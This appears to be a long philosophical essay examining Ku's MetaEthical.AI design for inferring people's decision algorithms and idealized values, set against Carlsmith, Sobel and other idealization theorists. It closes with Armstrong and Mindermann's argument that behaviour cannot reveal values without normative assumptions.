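The program needs a way to tell whether a proposed algorithm really describes the brain in front of it. Ku's test uses an implementation map, here written *f*, which translates brain states into decision states. Let *T* be the brain's own transition function and *D* the corresponding rule of the decision algorithm. The map passes if, for every brain state *s*,

*f*(*T*(*s*)) = *D*(*f*(*s*)).

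Suppose a waiter tells Anna that the kitchen has even odds of running out of beef. On the left-hand side of the equation, the program lets her neurons react to the news and then translates the resulting brain state. Perhaps the translation includes a credence of 0.5 that there will be beef. On the right-hand side, the program translates her brain state as the news arrives and then uses the algorithm to update it. If the algorithm gives 0.7, either the map or the algorithm is wrong. The map and algorithm also fail if both sides give the same results for everything that ever happens to Anna but would have given different results had the waiter said something else.

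Ku describes the algorithm as "isomorphic" to the brain's causal processes. Mathematicians usually reserve that word for a perfect one-to-one match, but the condition in the outline looks weaker, since it allows a function to translate many brain states into the same decision state. The function must do this if the algorithm is to be simpler than the brain. For example, Anna's credence about the beef presumably stays the same when one irrelevant neuron fires a millisecond late.

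Ku assumes unlimited computation because there are too many possible maps from brain states to decision states for a real computer to test them all. A brain of ten neurons, each either on or off, has 2^10 = 1,024 states. There are 2^1,024 ways to assign those states to just two decision states, which is more than 10^308. The number is far larger for a human brain, which has tens of billions of neurons.

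### A device that fits two descriptions

More than one algorithm can pass the test. For example, suppose a device has four states, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. It always alternates between *a* and *c* if it starts in either of those, and between *b* and *d* otherwise.

An analyst could translate *a* and *b* as 0 and *c* and *d* as 1. On this map the device is a toggle that changes its value at every step. Another could translate *a* and *c* as 0 and *b* and *d* as 1. On that map the device is a memory that holds its value forever.

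| Device moves | On the toggle map | On the memory map |
|---|---|---|
| *a* to *c* | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0 |
| *c* to *a* | 1 to 0 | 0 to 0 |
| *b* to *d* | 0 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| *d* to *b* | 1 to 0 | 1 to 1 |

Both maps pass, and the table shows no exceptions to either. Under the toggle map, if the device starts in *a* and moves to *c*, translating *c* gives 1. Translating *a* first gives 0, and running the toggle for one step then also gives 1. Under the memory map, both routes from *a* give 0.

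The condition excludes some descriptions. If the analyst translates *a* as 0 and the other three states as 1, then a device in state 1 sometimes stays there (when it moves from *b* to *d*) and sometimes leaves (when it moves from *c* to *a*), so no rule about 0 and 1 alone can predict its next state. There are fifteen ways to sort four states into groups, and seven of them meet the condition. One of the seven puts all the states into a single group and so describes the device as never changing.

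Someone could build this device from two neurons, one that switches on and off and one that keeps its state. The toggle map describes the switching neuron and the memory map describes the steady one, so both descriptions are true, but each omits half of the device. An analyst who wants *the* algorithm therefore needs a reason beyond accuracy to choose between them. Whether a brain also fits many descriptions, and whether they would be as harmless as these two, is a much larger question.

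### The criteria for choosing

Ku's outline gives four criteria for choosing the algorithm, starting with compression. The algorithm should achieve "a high rate of compression" of the brain's causal transition function. For a ten-neuron brain, a table of that function has 1,024 rows, each with a ten-bit next state, for a total of 10,240 bits. If an algorithm and its map together can reproduce the table from 1,000 bits, they have captured a good deal of its structure. The map has to count toward the total because an analyst could otherwise choose a trivially short algorithm and hide all the complexity in the map.

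*Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* describes compressing the brain's behavior, while the outline describes compressing its transition function. These would differ greatly if "behavior" meant only what Anna says and orders, since a lookup table with Anna's policy would match all of that but have a very different transition function from her brain's. The outline's wording shows that Ku also wants to explain the brain's inner workings.

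The algorithm should also be probabilistically coherent, meaning its credences should obey the laws of probability. If Anna gives rain a credence of 0.7, she should give no rain 0.3, and she should never think it more likely that the soup contains beef and carrots than that it contains beef. Ku extends this requirement to the causal models that the brain itself represents. If Anna understands how her smoke alarm works, hearing it go off should raise her credence that there is a fire, but setting it off with the test button should not.

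Ku's next criterion is instrumental rationality, which means choosing what serves one's own ends. Suppose Anna hears the waiter's warning and orders the beef anyway. If she thinks the beef has even odds of lasting, ordering it has an expected value of 5 to her, compared with 6 for the lentils, so she has made a mistake. But her order made sense if she disbelieved the waiter and put the chance of beef at 0.6 or more, or if lentils are worth less than 5 to her. The criterion favors these descriptions because she chose well under them. To choose between them, the program can check the rest of her brain. If she has a high credence that the beef will last, the brain state that plays this role should also make her surprised when the waiter comes back empty-handed and willing to bet on the beef.

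Ku applies the same standard to higher-order utility functions. Suppose Anna concludes that there is no relevant difference between cattle and dogs. A candidate scores higher if it describes her as then changing one of her two attitudes, as her principle requires, than if it describes her as accepting the principle and the conclusion but keeping both attitudes. Neither kind of rationality depends on being good, so a cruel man who pursues cruel ends efficiently, and approves of doing so, would get full marks.

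The last criterion is ambition, which means explaining as much as possible with the decision algorithm. Without it, the program might choose an algorithm that describes only Anna's knee-jerk reflex. In that algorithm, she "believes" that something has tapped her knee and "wants" to kick whenever that happens. The algorithm is perfectly coherent and its one desire is always satisfied, but it explains almost nothing about Anna.

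Only some of these criteria help with the four-state device. It has no inputs or outputs, so it has nothing to learn or choose, and coherence and rationality don't help. The toggle and the memory each need a two-line rule and each explain one neuron, so compression doesn't distinguish them. Ambition rules out the description in which nothing ever happens and favors the full account, "switch the first neuron and leave the second alone", over both partial ones. If an engineer connected a lamp to the switching neuron, the toggle would predict when the lamp lit up and the memory would not. Connecting the lamp to the steady neuron would reverse the result. Real brains have many such connections, to muscles and between their own parts, which provide many more ways to distinguish between descriptions using these criteria.

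### When the criteria disagree

The outline treats the tuple format and the implementation map as requirements. The remaining criteria are matters of degree, and Ku wants the algorithm that "best satisfies" them. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* lists these criteria without weights. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* says more briefly that the algorithm should best compress the brain's behavior "while maximizing charity", the interpretive rule that favors reading a person as coherent and rational. But the most compact description of a brain may not be the most charitable one, in which case a program can't maximize both and has to rank the criteria or trade them off at some rate.

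Suppose one candidate decision algorithm compresses Anna's transition function to a tenth of its original length and implies that she chooses her best option in 80 percent of situations. Another compresses it only to a fifth but implies that she does so in 95 percent. The first might describe Anna as having simple tastes and often making mistakes, while the second, more charitable candidate might describe her as having complicated tastes and usually getting what she wants. Because the candidates attribute different values to her, the relative weight of compression and charity helps determine which values the AI will eventually serve. Some critics would call that weighting itself a value judgment.

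Ambition conflicts with charity in a similar way. Suppose Anna's hand trembles and she spills her soup. An algorithm that explains everything her brain does must account for the tremor, which it could do by attributing to her a desire to spill the soup. A more charitable algorithm treats the tremor as noise outside her decisions, and so explains a little less. Leaving out the tremor is uncontroversial, but it is harder to decide whether to leave out a habit, a phobia or a bad mood.

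The criteria help somewhat with the case of the tired doctor who cares less about her patients at the end of a long shift. If fatigue also makes her misread charts, lose her keys and forget why she went into a room, then the general assumption that tiredness degrades whatever she is doing explains all of this more briefly than assuming that her values change every evening. Compression then favors treating the fatigue as interference. If tiredness affected only her concern for patients, that argument would not apply, and the choice would depend much more on the weights.

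Ku regards the design as a "scaffold". Someone who disagrees with one component might substitute a different philosophical theory, and perhaps replace every part while keeping some of the original's flavor. Ku hopes that any replacement would be more like the replacement of Newtonian mechanics, which engineers still use as an approximation, than like that of phlogiston, which chemists abandoned. The weighting of the criteria would be easy to change in the code, but it is harder to find a reason to prefer one weighting over another.

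### The debts to Chalmers and Dennett

Ku, a functionalist, said in the discussion of the 2021 talk that the design uses ideas from Chalmers and Dennett together to help specify the roles a physical state must play to be a belief or a desire.

For Chalmers, a physical system implements a computation when its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. The mirroring must cover what the system would do in other circumstances as well as what it actually does, partly to block the argument that any ordinary rock runs every program. Ku's requirement that the two routes always agree serves the same purpose. Dennett contributes a strategy for prediction. Someone playing against a chess computer can't follow its circuitry, but can predict much of its play by assuming that it wants to win and will find a strong move. The criteria of coherence and instrumental rationality build this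 assumption into the selection of an algorithm.

Combining the two ideas makes sense because each compensates for a weakness in the other. The toggle and the memory both satisfy Chalmers's condition, which applies equally to systems with no mental life, so it can't identify beliefs and desires on its own. Dennett's strategy identifies beliefs and desires, but it relies on outward behavior and would work just as well on a giant lookup table that happened to play good chess. Ku's algorithm has to both make sense of the agent and match what goes on inside it.

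One commenter on *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* doubted that "better explanation" has a fixed meaning here. Laplace's demon, an imagined being with perfect knowledge of physics, could predict which button a person will press, along with the position of every particle in that person's brain, without mentioning wants or beliefs. The commenter therefore questioned for whom an explanation in terms of wants and beliefs is better, and would prefer to tell such a being, "model me according to my own standards for intentionality".

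This question is especially difficult for Ku because an AI with unlimited computation and a complete causal model is more or less Laplace's demon, and has no practical use for a compact description of Anna. Ku therefore has to defend the criteria as an account of what it is to have beliefs and desires, not as a guide to what the AI would find convenient. This defense is fairly strong for compression. If a pattern in Anna's brain makes the brain's transition function shorter to write down, then the pattern is really there, and the demon could find it too (though the length of the description still depends partly on the language). Charity is harder to defend this way, since nothing in the physics of a brain favors a description on which its owner is rational.

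## How MetaEthical.AI moves from present values to idealized ones

The algorithm that Ku's program selects for Anna describes her as she is now, including her taste for beef, her revulsion at eating dogs and any grudges she holds. Ku doesn't want an AI to serve all of these. In the discussion of *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, Ku says he doesn't trust any human's morality as it stands, because even history's best people had serious failings in hindsight. He argues that aligning a superintelligence requires "superhuman performance on ethics". The next part of the program therefore works out what Anna would value if she better met her own standards.

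### The rational utility function

Ku calls the result Anna's rational utility function. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* defines it as the utility function that her decision algorithm would reach by making "more optimal decisions while avoiding unrelated distortions of value". These are higher-order decisions, and they are optimal if they maximize her higher-order utility. For example, Anna makes a higher-order decision when she drops a taste because it violates her principle about like cases, but not when she picks the tastiest dinner.

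This definition leaves open which standards Anna should have. Ku's program identifies each person's higher-order utility functions. Ku takes no official position on their contents, but suspects that in humans they amount to some version of reflective equilibrium. Anna's conscious desires and everyday moral opinions matter only if the standards she implicitly uses when she reflects would endorse them.

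A commenter on the 2021 talk worried about people whose social position gives them a reason not to reconsider their moral views. Ku replied that moral opinions are caused by status as well as by reasoning from one's own norms, and that the theory is based on the reasoning and leaves out the influence of status. This is a good answer if a man won't reconsider slavery because his friends would drop him. It doesn't help if his deepest standard is that decent people never reconsider, because his values may then already be ideal under the theory's definition.

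Ku first tried to extract a person's criteria from the brain and apply them directly. That would work for Clippy, the imaginary paperclip-making robot that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), because Clippy's programmers wrote its goal in a specific part of its architecture. Anna's principle about like cases isn't stored in one place like that. It might consist of unease when she catches herself in an inconsistency, a habit of looking for counterexamples, and the memory of a teacher she admired. By 2019 Ku had decided that brains were too messy for direct extraction, and that the program could only simulate many continuations of a person and combine them.

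A continuation is one way Anna's life and thinking could go on from the present. The final specification simulates every possible continuation and weights their utility functions by three factors. *Optimality* measures how well the continuation's decisions about its values satisfy Anna's higher-order standards. *Agential identity* measures how free the continuation is from unrelated distortion. Ku added this weight because simulated people can become very different from the original, and the program might otherwise report a stranger's values. *Likelihood* is how probable the continuation is.

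### Three futures for Anna

Suppose Anna has only three possible continuations. In one, she reads about the minds of cattle and dogs, thinks for a year, and mostly gives up beef. In another, she takes a job at a steakhouse chain, picks up her colleagues' view that only prigs worry about such things, and stops caring about consistency. In the third, she never thinks about it and stays as she is.

Ku's summary lists the weights but gives no formula for combining them. Multiplying them is the simplest choice, and the table uses it purely for illustration.

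| Continuation | Optimality | Agential identity | Likelihood | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflects | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.243 | 65% |
| Joins the steakhouse | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.030 | 8% |
| Stays the same | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.100 | 27% |

The steakhouse continuation is the most likely but counts least, because hardly any of its change in values comes from Anna's own standards. The continuation in which Anna doesn't change has a perfect identity score, but it leaves a conflict in her values that, by her own standards, she should resolve.

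Suppose the reflective Anna values a beef dinner at 3 and lentils at 8, the steakhouse Anna values them at 10 and 2, and the unchanged Anna at 10 and 6. The weighted average is 5.4 for beef and 7.0 for lentils, so the idealized Anna prefers lentils. Weighting by likelihood alone would have given 7.9 for beef and 4.6 for lentils.

The result also depends on the formula. If the program averaged optimality and identity before multiplying by likelihood, the shares would be about 50, 23 and 28 percent. Beef would then score 6.5 and lentils 6.1, so the idealized Anna would go back to eating beef, even though no fact about her brain has changed. The two formulas differ in how much they reduce the weight of a continuation that does badly on both measures. Ku needs a reason to prefer one formula, and that reason can't depend on already knowing what Anna ought to eat.

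The likelihood weight is puzzling too. If a persuasive vegetarian lives next door to Anna, continuations in which she hears the case for vegetarianism become more probable and count for more. It isn't obvious why having this neighbor should affect what is right for Anna. But without some such weight, a continuation that requires many coincidences would count as much as an ordinary one.

### From one person's concepts to a shared list of outcomes

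At this point Anna's idealized values are still expressed in her own concepts. She may want "the woman at number 12" to recover from an operation, while the woman's son wants "Mum" to recover. A program that compared the two expressions would find no overlap. Ku therefore restates each rational utility function *extensionally*, replacing a person's concepts with the events in the world that they refer to. Anna's and the son's functions then both refer to the same event, the woman's recovery.

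This step also corrects some mistakes. Carlsmith imagines that Alfred wants his new puppy, Doggo, to be happy, without knowing that Doggo is an unconscious robot. If no event in the world counts as Doggo being happy, Alfred's wish gives the AI nothing to bring about. Most people would accept that for Doggo, but they might be less comfortable if the program also discarded a devout person's wish to please a god because the AI's model of the world contained no such being.

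Ku then uses a social welfare function to combine the restated functions. In the version that the economist Kenneth Arrow introduced in 1951, this function takes each person's ranking of all the alternatives from best to worst and produces a single overall ranking (Nebel 2023). Ku suggests thinking of the result as a "center of gravity" between people's rational utility functions. The specification uses a social welfare function twice, once across one person's continuations and once across different people.

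A reader of the 2019 summary pointed out that such a compromise depends on how the program divides the world into outcomes. Suppose a town can build a park, a library or a clinic. Six residents rank them park, library, clinic. Four rank them library, clinic, park. Five rank them clinic, park, library. One natural center of gravity is the ranking with the fewest disagreements, counting one for each pair of options that each resident would put in the opposite order. Park, library, clinic wins with 18 disagreements. Clinic, park, library comes next with 20.

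If the program distinguishes a park with oaks from a park with elms, which every resident considers equally good, each disagreement about the park counts twice. The totals become 31 and 30, and the clinic wins. Ku answered that the initial version takes the ontology as given. That is a reasonable assumption for a prototype, but the ontology then has some influence over whose values prevail.

The same reader found a plainer flaw, which is that Ku's social welfare function ranked only outcomes, and that doesn't determine how to rank gambles. If Anna values beef at 10, lentils at 6 and no dinner at 0, she is better off with guaranteed lentils than with an even chance of beef or no dinner. If she valued lentils at only 4, she should take the gamble, but she would still rank the three outcomes in the same order. An AI is never certain what its actions will lead to, so a goal that can't rank gambles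 gives it very little guidance.

Ku called this a "nice catch" and said that the utility functions would probably have to range over lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes, instead of over outcomes alone. This repair works well for one person. If Anna is indifferent between a guaranteed dinner of lentils and a 60 percent chance of beef with a 40 percent chance of nothing, then the utility of lentils for her is six-tenths of the way from that of no dinner to that of beef. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that numbers of this kind can represent an agent's preferences over lotteries whenever those preferences meet a few consistency conditions.

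With two people, the scale of the numbers becomes a problem. Multiplying all of Anna's numbers by a thousand wouldn't change her own choices, but if they were then added to her sister's, Anna would win every dispute. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, argue that every social welfare function presupposes some comparison between people. The comparison may be of levels, such as the judgment that we are better off than the average slave in ancient Rome, or of amounts, such as the judgment that a mosquito net benefits a child more than giving up five dollars harms a donor. But each person's preferences form a separate ranking, and nothing in them obviously links one person's scale to another's.

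Harsanyi and others hoped to find the link in *extended preferences*, which rank alternatives such as being Makena with Makena's tastes and eating meat, and being Laurence with Laurence's tastes and eating fish. Greaves and Lederman think these preferences make sense but don't solve the problem. They argue that the approach must either override people's preferences about their own lives, leave a great many comparisons undecided, or accept a strange and ungrounded connection between what people prefer and what is better for them.

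Their target is a theory of well-being, and Ku could say that the program only needs a fair compromise, but even that requires a common scale. The averages for the three Annas assumed that a 10 from the steakhouse Anna meant the same as a 10 from the reflective one. A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post about idealizing one person's values, asked why anyone who doubts that a parliament of different people can settle such comparisons should trust a parliament of one person's possible selves.

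### Second-order desires and better-informed selves

Philosophers had worked on both halves of Ku's definition long before. In 1971 Harry Frankfurt argued that persons differ from other creatures in having desires about which of their desires should move them to act. He describes an unwilling addict who craves a drug but also wants to stay off it, and who wants to act on the second desire. Another addict, whom Frankfurt calls a *wanton*, has the same craving but doesn't care which desire he acts on. Ku's higher-order utility functions play a similar role, though they also cover how to reason and decide.

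Critics of Frankfurt asked why a desire should gain authority by being about another desire, and Carlsmith raises the same difficulty for idealization. He imagines Harriet, who wants a co-worker to suffer but wishes she didn't want this. Most people side with the wish, but both attitudes are Harriet's desires. Ku could reply that they have different roles, since a higher-order decision changes first-order values, whereas Harriet's spite is aimed only at her co-worker. But first-order desires can also change higher-order ones. If Harriet holds a grudge long enough, she may come to believe that forgiveness is for the weak, and the theory has to treat that change as a corruption of her standards rather than a correction.

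Carlsmith also worries about using higher-order attitudes to evaluate everything else a person values, because nothing else can then be used to evaluate those attitudes. Someone who learns that her favored method of reflection would make her abandon her friends might reasonably give up the method instead. Ku allows people to reject a higher-order criterion, but only by appealing to another criterion or by applying the criterion to itself. This may be enough if Ku's unofficial guess is right and human standards amount to reflective equilibrium, because particular judgments then help determine which principles survive. A person with more rigid standards would not have this safeguard.

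The other half of the definition, working out what someone would value under better conditions, comes from theories of what is good for a person. Henry Sidgwick considered a version in 1874. Richard Brandt argued in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. For example, someone who wants a career only because he has never pictured the daily work might lose the desire once he does.

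Simple versions of the idea have trouble with desires that full information would remove. A woman who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of her already knows and so has no desire to look it up. Peter Railton therefore identified a person's good with what the informed self would want the actual self to want. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* groups Railton's view with others in which an ideal version of a person advises the actual one. Michael Smith extended the approach from a person's good to reasons for action in *The Moral Problem* (1994). In his account, what we have reason to do is what our fully rational selves would want us to do in our actual circumstances.

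Smith expected fully rational people to converge on the same desires, but Ku does not rely on this. In the 2019 discussion, Ku mostly rejects norms that bind every possible agent and expects humans' values to overlap heavily because of their shared evolutionary history, with subtle differences from upbringing and environment. Ku's definition also does not explicitly require full information. The criterion is better decisions by Anna's standards, so if those standards require her to learn about cattle before judging, a continuation in which she does so scores higher.

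Carlsmith thinks that having full information would require a mind like that of "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the universe with tiny mirrored machines that compute something no human could understand, and says that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or has become an alien. Ku guards against such aliens with agential identity, which gives less weight to anyone whose values have changed for reasons outside the original standards. This doesn't help if every step from Joe to galaxy Joe satisfied the standards Joe started with.

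### Sobel's objections

The philosopher David Sobel published an influential critique of full-information theories in 1994, and Don Loeb published another in 1995. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* examines which of four objections from Sobel would also affect an AI that extrapolated a person's values.

One problem is that there are too many advisers. Anna's informed self at thirty may disagree with her informed self at sixty, and it seems arbitrary to listen to only one of them. Ku's aggregation responds directly to this problem. The post offers a similar solution, a parliament in which a person's possible selves vote and trade. It adapts an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who proposed a parliament of delegates for rival moral theories to help people unsure which theory is true. Both approaches need rules for combining the advisers' views, which brings back the difficulties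 about weights and scales.

Two more objections start from the claim that people can judge some lives only by living them. A nun and a gambler may each be unable to appreciate the other's life, so an adviser who tried both would bring the prejudices of the first life to the second. To avoid this, she might forget each life after living it and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel doubts that she could then judge the lives fairly, and suspects that the process might drive her mad. Ku's continuations don't need amnesia, since each one follows a single path, but this means that none of them has experienced all the lives they are jointly comparing.

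Yudkowsky, commenting on the post, denied that living a life always makes someone a better judge of it. He said that if he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin an excellent idea, but he doesn't want an AI to treat that as a reason to give him any. Ku's definition explains his reaction well. The addicted continuation of Yudkowsky knows more about heroin, but the drug changed its values in a way he wouldn't approve by his own standards, so the continuation gets a low score for agential identity.

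Sobel's remaining objection is that an adviser used to a perfect life might decide that the actual person would be better off dead, much as someone might despair of living with severe brain damage. Yudkowsky traced this to a known bias in human judgment: people feel a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain. Judging everything as a gain or loss from one's current position can lead to circular preferences, so a program that derives a consistent utility function already has to replace these reactions with evaluations of the outcomes themselves. An adviser corrected in this way would recognize that an improvement in the actual person's life is a large gain for that person. The reply is plausible, but the correction changes how people value things before extrapolation begins.

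Theories of this family still have supporters, including Fumagalli, in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*.

### Telling a distortion from a trait

Much of this depends on agential identity. A commenter on the 2019 summary asked how the program could recognize a distortion, since "One person's bias may be another person's taste". The commenter added that people's distortions are much of what makes them individuals, so removing them might turn everybody into the same perfectly rational person.

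Ku replied that a distortion is any change in value that doesn't come from satisfying higher-order criteria. Ku expects this definition to cover noise, biases and mere associations, though the specification doesn't list them. The definition doesn't cover every kind of irrationality. The program must simulate Anna in some particular circumstances, which will influence her in ways unrelated to her standards, and the definition is meant to correct for that influence.

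The definition applies only to changes, so it answers the fear about individuality better than the commenter allowed. Suppose Anna loves the smell of diesel because it reminds her of childhood trips with her father. That association is already part of her, so keeping it isn't a change, and a continuation of her will lose it only if it violates her standards.

The definition is less convincing about values that Anna doesn't have yet. Suppose that in one continuation she has a baby and comes to care about the child more than almost anything. She didn't come to love the child by applying a standard, so under the definition her love looks like a distortion. Ku could reply that most people already accept, by their own standards, that parenthood will change them. That is probably true, but people's standards are rarely detailed enough to cover every way they might change.

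Carlsmith gives a harder case, in which an altruist learns that reading a certain novel would turn him into an egoist. The novel contains no falsehoods or bad logic. He considers it brainwashing now, but would consider it a revelation after reading it. Asking his later self doesn't help, since nearly any process that changes a person's values can also make that person grateful for the change. Distrusting influences that could have persuaded him of anything would also count against love of one's hometown, since people who grow up elsewhere love other towns.

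Under Ku's test, the altruist's present standards determine whether the novel is a legitimate influence. It is legitimate if, by those standards, a vivid picture of another way of living is a reason to reconsider, and a distortion if only arguments are. This is better than asking the later self, and it rightly gives different answers for different people. But the altruist may never have settled what he thinks about novels. Carlsmith doubts that most people have a determinate plan for working out their values, and thinks that extracting one from the varied things they would do in different situations takes substantial interpretation. The program has to do that interpretation when it selects a decision algorithm, so a different balance between compression and charity could change whether the same novel counts as a legitimate influence or a distortion.

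### When the order of the arguments matters

Chappell worried that, on Yudkowsky's theory, the same person might settle permanently on different conclusions after hearing different arguments. Ku's weights don't remove this problem. Suppose Anna first hears the evidence about animal minds, decides that cattle and dogs are relevantly alike, and gives up beef. In another continuation, she first hears an argument about the long companionship of dogs and people, and decides that cattle are different. Each conclusion survives everything she learns later. Both continuations satisfy her standards equally well, contain no distortion, and are equally likely.

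The program has to give each Anna half the weight. If the first values protecting a cow and protecting a dog at 10 each, and the second values them at 0 and 10, the average is 5 for the cow and 10 for the dog. Neither Anna believes that a cow deserves exactly half as much protection as a dog, and both would find it hard to explain why it should, because the first sees no relevant difference between the animals and the second sees a decisive one.

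The average would be a sensible hedge, just as someone who didn't know which of two experts was right might split the difference. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* defends the parliamentary model in roughly this spirit, as a way for an AI to learn approximately what a person values, and concedes that it may fail as an account of what value is. Ku is offering a metaethics, which has to meet the more demanding standard of explaining what value is. According to a passage in *Against Utilitarianism*, a post about Sobel's work, philosophers who idealize usually take the idealized response to constitute the normative fact rather than track a fact that exists independently. On that view, there is no hidden truth about cattle for the two Annas to be uncertain about, so there is nothing to hedge against.

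Ku could accept that Anna's idealized values are sometimes indeterminate. Many useful concepts have vague boundaries; Carlsmith notes that bald people exist even though nobody can specify exactly how much hair disqualifies someone. He also expects a person's possible selves to agree about a good deal. Few of them will want to maximize the amount of helium in the universe, for example, so an AI could use their agreement to avoid outcomes that nearly all of them reject. That would be valuable protection against a disastrous AI, but it would help Anna much less in deciding whether to go on eating beef, since her possible selves disagree about that.

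## The view that values cannot be inferred without normative assumptions

Ku's program favors descriptions that portray Anna as coherent and rational. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that every method of working out what people want needs a normative assumption of this kind. They presented their 2017 paper in 2018 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

### Two unknowns and one observation

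In reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function and a machine learns to collect as much reward as it can. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine observes a person's actions and tries to infer which reward function that person is pursuing.

To infer a person's values from their choices, a machine has to assume something about how well the person pursues those values. The simplest assumption is that people always choose the best option. Another, Boltzmann rationality, allows for mistakes. It assumes that people choose each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so they make large mistakes less often than small ones. But people also make the same mistake repeatedly. A student who always underestimates how long an essay will take will start each one the night before it is due. A machine that models mistakes only as random will see this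 choice dozens of times and wrongly infer that he enjoys working under pressure.

The machine therefore has to infer how the student plans as well as what he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann represent the first of these by a *planner*, *p*, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. All the person's skill, bias and carelessness goes into the planner. The numbers in the reward function, *R*, lie between −1 and 1. A pair (*p*, *R*) is *compatible* with an observed policy π if

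*p*(*R*) = π,

which means that someone who wanted *R* and planned in the manner of *p* would do exactly what this person does.

The paper makes the observer's job as easy as possible by assuming that he already knows the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that will never arise, so he can learn nothing more by watching. He is like someone who knows that two numbers multiply to 12 and has to say what the second number is.

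### Any values fit any behavior

A hypothetical hamster can be hungry or full and can eat or rest. It eats when hungry and rests when full. Most people would say it wants food when it needs food and otherwise wants to save its energy.

But suppose someone claims that the hamster wants to starve, so it gets a reward of 1 for resting when hungry and −1 for eating. The hamster's behavior doesn't refute this, because the hamster may be very bad at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem generalizes this point. For every policy π and every reward function *R*, some planner *p* satisfies *p*(*R*) = π. To prove this, let *p* be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then *p*(*R*) = π for any *R*, including the one on which the hamster wants to starve.

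A result that the paper takes from Tom Everitt and colleagues limits how far an AI can reduce its risk by choosing a policy that does tolerably well under every reward function. The *regret* of a policy under a reward function is the highest expected total reward that any policy could achieve, minus the expected total reward of this policy. Let *M* be the largest regret that any policy has under any reward function. Then every policy has a regret of at least *M*/2 under some reward function.

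To see why, take a reward function *R* under which the gap between the best and worst policies is *M*, and compare it with −*R*, under which every policy earns the negative of what it earns under *R*. A policy's regrets under *R* and −*R* add up to *M*, so at least one of them must be *M*/2 or more. Suppose an AI has to serve Anna dinner and knows only that beef is worth 1 to her and lentils −1, or the reverse, with an empty plate worth 0 either way. Serving either dish risks a regret of 2, while serving the empty plate guarantees a regret of 1.

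Researchers already knew that behavior doesn't fully reveal rewards, even when people make no systematic mistakes. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), an expert's choices identify a reward function only up to a "state-dependent potential". Roughly, such a potential might add five points when a walker enters a park and subtract five when the walker leaves, so it doesn't affect which route home is best. Observing the expert in many different environments can reduce this ambiguity, but the ambiguity about planners remains, because a planner that ignores rewards can reproduce any behavior in every environment.

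Armstrong and Mindermann describe their theorem as an instance of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". The policy is the "is", and to get from it to a reward function, the observer needs a prior probability for each planner, which the policy doesn't provide.

### Simple explanations that explain nothing

The paper's main claim is that choosing the compatible pair with the lowest Kolmogorov complexity does not solve the problem raised by the theorem, because three useless pairs are always close to the simplest. Without this claim, the theorem would be little cause for concern. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of data points, and scientists cope by preferring simple ones. The planner in the proof looks contrived, so Occam's razor would be the obvious way to exclude it. The three useless pairs for the hamster are as follows.

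| Pair | Planner | Reward for eating when hungry | Resting when hungry | Eating when full | Resting when full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Follows π whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

All three pairs predict the hamster's behavior perfectly, but an AI trying to help the hamster would act very differently depending on which pair it accepted. If it accepted the indifferent pair, it would think nothing it did could matter to the hamster. If it accepted the anti-greedy pair, it would keep food away from the hamster until the hamster was full.

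The greedy pair looks sensible only because this hamster never makes a mistake. The pair gives a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does. If Anna's trembling hand spills her soup, the pair implies that she wanted to spill it, and an AI that served these values could never help her do better. The pair also portrays her as perfectly rational, so charity alone would favor it. Ku must exclude it with the other criteria, especially the requirement that the algorithm match the brain's inner workings.

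The argument that these pairs are simple starts with a lower limit on the length of any compatible pair. Suppose the shortest program for Anna's policy is a billion bits long. Adding the instruction "apply this planner to this reward function" to any compatible pair also gives a program for her policy. If that instruction takes 50 bits, no compatible pair can be more than 50 bits shorter than a billion. The useless pairs can then be built by adding a short instruction to the policy's shortest program. The indifferent pair adds "ignore the reward and do this", and the greedy pair adds "give 1 for doing this and 0 for anything else". If each addition also takes about 50 bits, these pairs are within about 100 bits of the simplest possible pair.

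Reversing someone's values adds just as little complexity. The planner −*p* negates whatever reward function it receives and then does what *p* would do. The two minus signs cancel, so (−*p*, −*R*) produces the same policy as (*p*, *R*). If (*p*, *R*) is the correct account of Anna, then (−*p*, −*R*) is only a few symbols longer, but under it she wants the opposite of everything she really wants and is systematically bad at getting it.

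Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, so someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the correct pair and every other pair takes millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which short programs can perform operations such as negating a reward function or picking the largest number from a list. Most real programming languages meet this condition, but Armstrong and Mindermann leave readers to judge by intuition how short the programs must be.

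Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. Penalizing slow programs wouldn't rule out the indifferent planner, which runs the program for Anna's policy only once per choice. The greedy planner might run it ten times, because it checks every available action against the policy. But it too needs only one run if it receives the reward function as source code, because it can recognize the trick and look up the action directly. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but a programmer could get around this by using the indifferent pair in half of Anna's possible situations and the greedy pair in the rest.

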